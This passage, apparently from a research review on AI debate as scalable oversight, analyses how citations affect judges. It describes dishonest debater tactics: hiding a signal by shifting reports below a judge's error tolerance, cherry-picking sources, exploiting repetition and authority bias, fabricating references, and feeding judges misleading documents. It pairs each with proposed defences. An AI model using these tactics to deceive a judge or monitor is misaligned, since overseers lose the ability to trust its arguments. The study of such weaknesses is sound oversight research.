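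Their formal version breaks the debate into *T* small steps of a computation. At each step, the debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1. The opponent can challenge a report, and the judge then checks it against samples from the oracle. Everyone estimates probabilities from samples, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. The debater can exploit this tolerance by shifting every report by a small amount Δ, in a direction that depends on the hidden fact, such as the cause of the damage.

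Holland and colleagues prove that this costs the debater almost nothing if Δ is below 1/(16*d*). Here *d* is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to errors in single steps. The debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself accepts the claim. Meanwhile, the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

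Δ²*T*

until it levels off. No single report is wrong enough to challenge, but together they form a signal.

In a second example, which involves no shifted reports, a program searches a list for marked entries and returns one, any of which is a correct answer. If three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, the position of the returned entry is a clue to which half has more. Similarly, a debater may have several trials that would prove its point, and the judge can learn something beyond the point itself from which trial it chooses.

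The theorems have not been tested on language models, and they concern how much the transcript reveals, not whether the judge comes to believe something false. Holland and colleagues mention a version in which the debater steers the judge towards a chosen belief, but do not analyse it. With *d* = 150, the largest shift the theorem covers is just under 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, far more than an ordinary debate would have. But choosing one article over another is a much larger intervention than moving a probability by 1/2,400, so a few citations might reveal or suggest a great deal.

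As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a persistent drift. The judge averages the signed errors in the last *N* reports and rules against the debater if the average is too far from zero. Random errors tend to cancel over a long window, leaving any steady shift easier to detect. When *d* = 150, a window of 256 steps can detect a shift of 1/2,400. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that shifts its reports steadily wins less than 1% of the time. The guarantee does not cover every other way of hiding a signal, and a longer window means more work for the judge.

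A judge might be able to check citations in a similar way, by comparing the sources a debater has cited over many debates with random samples from its search logs. One favourable source is weak evidence of cherry-picking, but a debater that consistently cites the most favourable tenth of what it finds is choosing sources because they support its answer.

### Which sources models believe

When sources disagree, a judge has to decide which to trust. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages that supported opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They measured how often a model's answer matched each passage, then edited the passages to see what changed.

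Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a line at the top that identified the question made a passage win substantially more often. Adding scientific references or changing the tone had little effect or made the passage less convincing. The models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which are now several generations old. *MillStone* (2025) also warns that the wording of the prompts may have strongly biased the answers.

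*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) later tested how the source given for a fact affects whether a model chooses it. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, so no model could know the right answer from training. They attributed each fact to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual.

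The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when one social media user's fact appeared twice, every model came to favour it over the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. The average shift was about 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when two different users stated the same fact in separate tables, but only 6 points when both users' names appeared above a single table.

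The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources behind it. Alice could exploit this by quoting the same finding from several pages. A debate interface could reduce the effect by showing the finding once, with every page that repeats it listed underneath.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Combining extra training on one small model with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. The tests all used short tables and multiple-choice answers without step-by-step reasoning, so a model that reasons through a debate may behave differently.

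Newer models can also give a single page too much weight. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), one piece of false evidence, revised over three rounds to be more convincing, raised GPT-5's belief score to 85.4%. Because that evidence was fabricated, a check that cited sources exist might catch a citation to it in a debate, but it would not catch a real page that was just as persuasive and wrong.

### What a search brings back

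Debaters can cite only what their search tools find, and those tools do not sample the web evenly. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above the results) on 11,500 queries. The sources overlapped little. Ordinary search was significantly more likely to return popular sites and sites run by governments or educational institutions. Two debaters with different search tools may therefore have different evidence to choose from.

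A growing part of that evidence is machine-written. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search services. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, classified about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

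These figures are probably low. In a trial on 105 articles from sites known for machine-written news, Pangram missed 31%, assuming all the articles were AI-generated. Even if a machine-written page is accurate, it may only restate other pages, and citing it then adds no new evidence.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens as such pages accumulate. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten real web pages and added up to 20 that a small model had written by combining the originals. With all 20 added, 67% of the pages were machine-written, but so were about 80% of the top ten search results. The accuracy of the answers barely changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% when pages were ranked by matching words. Someone measuring only accuracy would not have noticed that most of the evidence now came from rewritten copies.

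In a second test, the added pages contained deliberate errors. When a language model ranked the results, nearly all of these pages stayed out of the top ten. When the word-matching method ranked them, the pages took 19% of the top ten places. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited them, but its task was to answer correctly, while a debater assigned the false answer would search for those pages.

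Propaganda networks can produce many copies too. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network creates no original content but collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Five working links to its sites could therefore all trace back to the same broadcast.

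Researchers disagree about how often this material reaches chatbot users. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts and found much lower rates. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues attribute these cases to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to successful manipulation.

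Thirteen prompts are too few to settle the matter, and a debater may do worse than an ordinary chatbot because it can deliberately search for terms that return few reliable sources. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes how false stories spread when many sites repeat the same distinctive terms. A debater that searches for those terms may find little besides the false stories.

### Allowlists, ratings and disclosure

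Debate organisers can restrict which sources count, for example by using a blocklist to exclude known bad sites. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the language model's training data, and organisers could apply the same filter to search results. However, they would have to keep adding new sites to the blocklist, and it wouldn't exclude an obscure page that nobody has assessed.

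An allowlist, which admits only approved sites, solves that problem but can also exclude most citations. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the 25 most cited domains accounted for only 2.9% of the machine-written pages. Allowing only those domains would have excluded nearly all such pages, along with 76% of all citations.

Debaters may also be unable to read approved sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined the files websites use to specify what automated visitors may read. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23% in September 2023. Obeying these files is voluntary, but a debater whose search tool obeys them will find misinformation easier to access than good journalism.

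The more basic objection to an allowlist is that every debate then depends on its compilers' judgement. If the approved institutions share a mistake, the honest debater may be unable to cite the source that would correct it. Nurses might notice that patients on the sleeping pill are falling, and a journal or drug regulator might not publish anything about it until much later. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that the views of people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than the official one.

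Source ratings leave more of the decision to the judge. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sites on political bias and factual accuracy. A judge can use a rating to decide how much a source should change the odds that an answer is correct. If studies from a strong publisher are right 80% of the time and those from a weak one 55% of the time, a single strong study multiplies the odds by 4, while four weak ones multiply them by only (0.55 / 0.45)⁴, or about 2.2.

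Ratings share some of the bias of an allowlist, since somebody has to assign them. They also describe a whole site rather than individual claims. One passage that Wan and colleagues collected on aspartame comes from Reuters, a news agency with a strong reputation, and quotes the head of the International Sweeteners Association dismissing a cancer review as based on "widely discredited research". A debater could attribute that judgement to Reuters and benefit from its rating, although the words come from a trade body with an interest in the result.

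With disclosure, nobody has to decide in advance which publishers to trust. The judge and the opponent see the debater's queries, the results and the pages it passed over, and an unfamiliar source can still count if it proves reliable. But someone has to read the log, and an honest debater may have to explain why it ignored dozens of bad pages. An allowlist makes most sense where one source is definitive, as a statute is on its own wording. On a disputed scientific question, disclosure together with ratings would keep more of the evidence available and let the judge see a selection like Alice's.

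## How often judges check sources, and how unchecked citations sway them

A link or search log can correct a judge's mistake only if the judge opens it. The checking rate is the share of citations a judge opens or tests before deciding. Experiments with ordinary readers suggest this rate is low, and that citations make an answer more convincing to people who never look at them.

### How often people look

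In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how often people checked citations on a question-answering website built for the study. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered each in at most three sentences. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations appeared as numbers, and moving the mouse over a number revealed a web address. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search on the answer. For others, the software picked them at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

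Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 hovered over at least one, and they did so in an average of 2.3 answers out of ten. The other 58% never looked at a source.

Even 9.8% probably overstates how much people checked the sources. Someone who sees only a link's address may notice that it leads to an unrelated site, but can't tell whether the answer misreports the page. The 9.8% is also a share of answers, and about half of the answers with citations had five, so people probably looked at a smaller share of the individual citations.

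Occasional checking gives less protection when some judges never check. If every judge checked a random 9.8% of citations, a debater who used seven bad ones would have about a 49% chance of going undetected (0.902⁷). But if 58% of judges never check, that chance can't fall below 58%, however many bad citations the debater uses.

Debate judges might check more than this. Ding and colleagues paid participants a flat two dollars, and participants could ask questions they already knew the answers to. A debate judge usually faces an unfamiliar question, knows that at least one side is wrong, and may earn points for a correct verdict. But a long debate with several citations on each side takes much more work to check than a three-sentence answer.

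The debates with human judges described in earlier sections can't settle this, because they were designed so that no judge could open a source.

### What a citation does to trust

Ding and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with citations than to answers without, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

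The gap between random and relevant citations is puzzling, because the two looked identical until someone hovered over them. The few people who hovered over random citations may have lost a lot of trust, perhaps in later answers too. The groups may also have differed by chance. Each person gave about ten ratings, but the analysis treats all the ratings as independent, which can make chance differences between people look more significant than they are.

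Answers with random citations that someone had looked at averaged a rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that is not statistically significant. A bad citation therefore seems to lose its advantage once a reader looks at it, although this comparison includes fewer than 193 answers.

People who checked an answer also tended to trust it less. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The correlation fits that idea, but it doesn't show whether doubt led people to check or checking led them to doubt. If doubt leads people to check, they are least likely to check the citations attached to the most convincing false claims.

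A much larger experiment gives a better estimate of the effect on trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 people to match the US adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them.

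References had small but statistically significant effects, raising trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. Highlighting statements to show Google's level of confidence in them reduced trust by 0.157 points. References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. References had a larger effect on people without a college degree than on graduates.

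Faulty references raised trust about as much as valid ones, with a difference of 0.021 points. But this was a mild test, because Li and Aral replaced just one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one in each of seven answers. They left the other two answers unchanged because Google's original references were already faulty. Participants would have had to open the replaced link to notice the problem. Half of them finished the survey in about 11 minutes or less, which leaves at most 75 seconds per answer.

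Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so they didn't ignore the links entirely. Participants who trusted the answers more also clicked more, but spent less time on each answer. This second result includes participants who saw no references, so it is weak evidence about source checking.

If valid and faulty references raise trust equally, debaters benefit from citing sources whether or not the citations are accurate. This benefit may cancel out when both debaters cite sources for everything, but not when an honest debater admits to having no source for a claim and the opponent invents one. However, the two experiments measured trust ratings, not how often a citation changed someone's mind about which of two answers was right.

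### Judges who never learn the answer

A judge who sees many debates might learn which debaters to distrust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning with an AI adviser. People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the adviser and answered those again. The adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, as in consultancy.

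When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied 67% of the time on an adviser with a record of being right and 21% of the time on one with a record of being wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%.

Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, so they did not test citations. But their result suggests why checking matters over a series of debates. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where nobody can tell the judge the right answer afterwards, so opening a source is one of the few ways a judge can discover that a debater has been unreliable.

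### How researchers test for authority bias

Language models often serve as judges, and citations can sway them too. Authority bias is the tendency to believe a statement more because it invokes an authority, regardless of the evidence. Researchers test for this bias by adding a made-up reference to an answer without changing the claim.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this test. Let *Q* be a question, *R*₁ the better of two answers and *R*₂ the worse one. The judge *J* first compares the original answers:

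*y* = *J*(*Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂).

A language model then invents a plausible book, complete with author and year, and adds it to the worse answer. Writing *g* for this change, the judge compares the answers again:

*y′* = *J*(*Q*, *R*₁, *g*(*R*₂)).

The judge's robustness rate is the share of pairs for which *y* and *y′* are the same. Ye and colleagues used 150 pairs for this test. In one of their examples, an answer claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites page 143 of an invented textbook on comparing decimals. An unbiased judge would reject the answer with or without the citation.

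The method isolates the effect of the reference well because nothing else in the answer changes. But a model judge may change its verdict when given the same prompt twice. A robustness rate of 95%, for example, would indicate authority bias only if the judge repeated its verdict more than 95% of the time on unchanged answers.

Ye and colleagues tested models for 12 kinds of bias and found that advanced models did well overall but were still significantly biased on some tasks. The models they tested are now about two years old.

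### Claims of expert approval

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler appeal to authority. GPT-4o wrote faulty solutions to mathematics problems from six collections, and human reviewers checked the results. Model judges then scored each solution's correctness from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive line, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had thoroughly validated the solution.

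This line raised the average score in 18 of 24 combinations of judge and problem collection, by an average of 2.5%. That figure leaves out the six combinations where the line had no effect or lowered the score, so the typical effect is smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the judges, raised its average score on one collection from 4.20 to 4.45.

The starting scores are arguably more worrying than the increases. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored faulty solutions above 4 out of 5 on four of the six collections before anyone tried to persuade it. Some of these solutions may have deserved partial credit for their sound steps, but failing to notice mistakes still seems to have inflated the scores more than the claim of expert approval did.

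The experiment also did not involve references. A judge has little reason to believe that an unnamed expert approves, and such a claim is less specific than a citation with an author, a title and a page number.

### Wrong answers with invented references

Invented references had much larger effects in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A language model rewrote each wrong answer to include fabricated citations, references to institutions and scholarly jargon, while the correct answers stayed plain. Three model judges then had to pick the correct answer in each pair.

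Yin and colleagues compared four procedures. In the first, the judge received ordinary instructions. In the second, the instructions warned it about authority bias. In the third, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for that bias, and then decided again. In the fourth, a separate model trained to detect four other kinds of bias critiqued the verdict before the judge decided again. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

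| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warning | Self-review | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

With ordinary instructions, the smallest judge did no better than chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in about one in five cases.

The table does not include accuracy on the original answers, so hard questions could explain some of the errors. A second test by Yin and colleagues makes this less likely. It also used TruthfulQA, but the wrong answers sounded confident and the right ones hesitant, with no added citations. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 99.0% of the time and the other two judges about 92% to 93%. Every judge scored lowest on authority bias among the seven biases Yin and colleagues tested.

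The rewriting mixed citations with jargon and the names of institutions, so citations may account for only part of the effect. The judges also saw no reply from an opponent. In a debate, an opponent could point out that a source doesn't exist, which would give the judge a reason to doubt the citation.

### What a warning can do

The warning helped every judge more than self-review did. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong under ordinary instructions, the warning corrected 62 and self-review corrected 28. The totals also imply that about three correct verdicts became wrong under the warning.

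When reviewing its own verdict, the model often identified a citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still classed the verdict as unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. Asking a judge whether it was biased is therefore a poor substitute for telling it beforehand to discount unsupported references. Khan and colleagues similarly found that model judges took account of verification marks on quotations only under strict instructions.

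The judge also benefits from knowing what to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, its accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%. The organisers of a debate that requires citations know in advance that invented references are a risk, so they can tell the judge to look for them.

However, warnings may not work against every appeal to authority. Hwang and colleagues also instructed judges to resist persuasion, but the added lines still substantially influenced the scores.

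A warning could also make a judge ignore good evidence. In the test by Yin and colleagues, only the wrong answers had citations, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have scored well. In a real debate, however, both sides cite sources. If Alice invents a study about the sleeping pill and Bob cites a real review of 20 trials, a judge that discounts both citations misses the best evidence in the debate. Measuring this effect would require a test with genuine citations on the correct side and false ones on the other.

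### Influences that the judge does not mention

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found in *The Silent Judge* that reading a judge's reasons is a poor way to detect authority bias. They gave two models 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum, with labels about who had written each answer. They then swapped the labels and measured how the models' choices changed.

GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect on GPT-4o. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, swapping the dates changed this share by 16 points.

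Neither model mentioned the labels in any of its explanations, and both justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness. The instructions called for only a brief reason and listed correctness and clarity as things to consider, so little in them would have led the models to mention anything else. Longer explanations might have revealed more.

The labels described whole answers, not cited sources, but a citation also includes a name and a date. A debater might gain an advantage by citing the most recent page or the most prestigious institution, and the judge's explanation might not show this. Swapping the names or dates and rerunning the judge is a more reliable test than reading its explanation.

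### Judges that verify and judges that summarise

A judge can test a debater's claim or take the debater's word for it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines how this choice relates to the benefit of debate. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, running on the same model, agrees or disagrees with the solution and argues for its view. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the judge hears only from the proposer. Neither the proposer nor the critic has an assigned side, so neither has to defend an answer it believes to be wrong.

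Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models. The researchers attribute the difference to what they call a usable advantage, which has two parts.

1. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution.
2. The judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to verify, not as testimony to summarise.

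Accuracy here means macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

To measure verification, the researchers reviewed the judges' written verdicts with a questionnaire. It asked whether a judge worked through the problem itself, cited the debaters' statements and, if it accepted a wrong solution, made up an explanation for it. For the programming tasks, they reviewed about 20 transcripts for each of the four possible outcomes (accepting or rejecting a right or wrong solution). The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge verified the answer. In the short debate, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's first response.

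| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate (macro-F1 points) | Verified in consultancy | Verified in debate | Verified in short debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
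| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The gains in the last two rows are not statistically significant. The gain in the first row is sensitive to the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

For the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected correct ones. In the other two pairs, the judge checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked the solution in 82% of the reviewed verdicts without a critic, but only 31% with one. It seems to have relied on the critic to have already checked the solution.

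This doesn't prove that the failure to verify caused the poor results. In both pairs that did not benefit, the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so even a careful judge would have had little to gain from it. Separating the two explanations would require a pair with a good critic and a judge that doesn't verify, and the five pairs included none. Because there were so few pairs, the researchers describe the condition as a hypothesis.

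The verification rates cover only correct verdicts, so they do not show how often a judge checked and still got the answer wrong. A judge may also write out a derivation after settling on a verdict, so the transcript would look like verification even though the judge had relied on the critic.

The judges in this study could verify a solution by reasoning, whereas verifying a citation means opening a page. But a similar failure seems possible in debates over sources. If Bob objects that Alice has misreported a trial, a judge might treat his objection as testimony and weigh his word against hers, instead of opening the report to verify it.

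### Giving the judge the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, measured how much seeing the source helps a model judge. They gave the same judges the same text with and without the source that the text was supposed to reflect.

In one case, someone wanted to know how much people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The model answered that the retrieved passages didn't give enough information to work this out. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. The same judge flagged the answer when given the passages, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

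Kumar and colleagues measured judges' balanced accuracy on a collection of claims with known labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as the cheapest, but every judge scored far higher with the source than any judge did without it. In a debate about sources, letting a modest judge read them may therefore help more than paying for a better judge.

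The judge doesn't need to read the whole source. In a test with another collection, reading only the most relevant 11% of the source uncovered 98% as many errors as reading the full text. Mixing the true source with ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. These results favour asking debaters to cite a specific passage over letting them submit whole documents, though the opponent may need the rest of the document to show that a passage is out of context.

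A wrong source can lead a judge to make more false complaints. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a plausible but wrong document of the same length, the judge's false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A dishonest debater who controls what the judge reads could supply such a document to make an honest opponent's claims look unsupported. In a different test, requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence from the source for each complaint reduced false complaints, but only from 3.36 to 2.88.

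Kumar and colleagues handed the sources to the judges, so their results give the benefit of reading a source, not the chance that a judge would choose to open it. Suppose a judge opens a random share *c* of the sources, and reading one raises its balanced accuracy from *a*₀ to *a*₁. Its average gain is

*c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

Model judges gained about 21 percentage points from reading every source. A judge that opened sources only 9.8% of the time, the rate at which participants in Ding and colleagues' study hovered over citations, would gain only about 2 points (0.098 × 21).

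A judge could do better by opening the sources most likely to be bad, but the judge would have to doubt the right citations, and a well-made false one tends to remove doubt. In tests by Yin and colleagues, judges given ordinary instructions often preferred the answer with invented references.

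## Limited checking, penalties and the opponent as checker

Making a few checks can leave a judge worse off than making none. This happened in the 2026 experiment with debates about fictional worlds, where the judge could ask a limited number of yes/no questions about a text that only the debaters could read.

### A few questions about the text

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three invented continents, along with 106 questions that required combining several facts about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, debated each question three times, with one copy assigned a plausible wrong answer. The 318 debates had three rounds each.

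After reading a transcript, the judge could question another copy of the 70B model, which could read the description. The judge could ask only whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judges saw the same transcripts under each question limit, so only the number of questions changed. The table gives the deceptive win rate.

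| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

The run with 20 questions covered only 39 debates. The smaller judge had no such run because asking many questions produced more text than it could process.

With two questions, the larger judge got 30 debates wrong instead of 6. To find out why, the experimenter read debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them.

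In about 60% of these cases involving the larger judge, the judge had asked about a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater and received the answer "no". One question was whether the text stated that a government body had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The correct answer was "not addressed", but the model answered "no", which undermined the honest debater's case. A judge can turn a sound claim into one that the text does not support by adding one detail to the question.

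The smaller judge usually failed differently. In about 80% of its cases, it asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and concluded this debater had the better argument. Suppose both sides in the blockade debate accept that the state lost its supply of foreign tin. The text would confirm this whichever answer was right, so the confirmation should not change the judge's odds. An accurate citation on a side issue could mislead a judge in the same way.

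This was a small, informal study, so its numbers are uncertain. Three debates on the same question are likely to have similar results, so the 318 debates provide less evidence than debates on 318 separate questions would. Even if all three debates on a question always ended the same way, leaving only 106 independent results, the larger judge's rise from 1.9% to 8.8% would be a little over twice its standard error. The smaller judge's increases are less certain. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence, because a judge with a true error rate of 1.9% would make no mistakes in 39 debates almost half the time.

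The larger judge also had little to gain from checking. Without any questions, it made only six mistakes that checks could correct and 312 correct decisions that they could overturn. The experimenter suggests that the debaters may have been too weak to build a convincing false case. With stronger debaters, the judge would make more mistakes without checks, and the same checks might help.

The debaters had no web access and cited no sources, and the judge received a one-word answer instead of a passage. A judge who read the passage about the penalty could have seen that it did not mention a dispute. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against brief, unexplained fact-checks than against letting a judge open a source.

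### When a fabricated citation pays

Even infrequent checks may help if the risk of detection deters debaters from cheating. Suppose a debater loses automatically when a check exposes a fabricated citation. Let *c* be the checking rate and *d* the chance that a check detects the fake. Let *w*₁ be the debater's chance of winning with an undetected fake, and *w*₀ its chance without one. Fabrication pays when

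(1 − *cd*)*w*₁ > *w*₀.

To deter it, *cd* must therefore be at least 1 − *w*₀/*w*₁. As an illustration, suppose a fake citation raises the chance of winning from 25% to 40%. Then *cd* must reach

1 − 0.25/0.40 = 0.375.

If each check detects 90% of fakes, the judge has to check about 42% of citations to keep a fake from improving a debater's chance of winning. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study hovered over a source in only 9.8% of answers. If the judge checked citations at that rate, a debater with a fake citation would win 36% of the time even if every check were perfect, compared with 25% for an honest debater.

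Infrequent random checks deter a debater from using many fakes better than they deter a single one. If each fake has a 10% chance of detection, five fakes all escape only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Assuming five are no more persuasive than one, the debater's chance of winning falls to about 24%, slightly lower than with no fakes. One well-placed fake would still improve the debater's chance of winning, to 36%.

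A heavier penalty reduces the amount of checking needed. If detection costs the debater this debate and *L* further wins, fabrication stops paying when

*cd* ≥ (*w*₁ − *w*₀) / (*w*₁ + *L*).

In the example, the threshold drops from 37.5% to about 11% when a debater who is caught forfeits one further win, and to about 4% when the debater forfeits three. A developer training debaters could impose such a penalty by subtracting reward. But a heavier penalty also does more damage when the check is wrong.

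Fabrication is also easier to detect than misattribution or cherry-picking, so a penalty that deters it might lead a debater to misuse real sources instead. A low rate of detected fabrication therefore does not show that debaters are using evidence honestly.

### What false alarms cost

Automatic losses also punish honest debaters when a checker makes mistakes. Suppose, again for illustration, that a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound citations and tests all ten of an honest debater's citations. The chance of at least one false alarm is

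1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

The honest debater would lose 18% of debates because of false alarms, however good its arguments were. With only two citations it would lose 4%, so the rule would discourage citing sources, which a citation requirement is meant to encourage.

Checking 42% of citations at random instead of all of them would reduce the loss from false alarms to about 8%. Confirming each alarm with a second, independent check of the same accuracy would reduce the loss to 0.4%, even if the checker tested all ten citations, but the checker would miss more fakes.

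A false-alarm rate of 2% may be achievable when checking that a source exists and is quoted accurately, but it is optimistic when checking that the source supports the claim, where models and people often disagree. At 10%, an honest debater with ten citations would lose 65% of debates to false alarms. Automatic loss therefore suits confirmed fabrication better than a disputed reading of a source, which the judge could weigh as part of the argument.

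### Who should check

A program can check that every cited source exists and is quoted accurately, so a debater can't count on an invented source going unexamined. It can do this before the judge reads the argument and is influenced by a false citation. It is less useful for deciding whether an omission matters.

The opponent is better placed to find a misleading use of a real source. It can read the page, it knows which citations the other side's case depends on, and it gains from exposing a fault. A random check of one citation in ten has a 10% chance of finding the only bad one, while a well-informed opponent may check that one first. Suppose the opponent spots a misattribution half the time and the judge upholds 80% of its valid objections. The chance of detection is then 40%, just above the threshold in the example, even though the judge opens only the sources the opponent disputes.

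But an opponent also gains from false objections. A dishonest debater could challenge all ten of an honest debater's citations, leaving the judge to check every one or guess which challenges are worth checking. The debaters therefore can't be the final authority on each other's sources.

The judge has no stake in the result and can settle objections, but has limited time and may misunderstand a technical source. A sensible division of labor would have a program check that every cited source exists and contains the quoted words, the opponent choose which sources to dispute, and the judge read the disputed passages. To avoid the mistakes in the limited-questions experiment, the judge should also ask whether a confirmed fact is relevant to the answer.

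### Narrowing the debate to one claim

Theoretical work on debate relies on a similar division of labour. One debater supports its answer with several smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The debaters break that claim down the same way until they reach one that the judge can test directly.

In the sleeping pill debate, the dispute over the swapped columns is about a claim of this kind. The judge can settle it by checking one table in the trial report. If Alice misreported the figures, she loses, and the judge does not have to evaluate the rest of her case.

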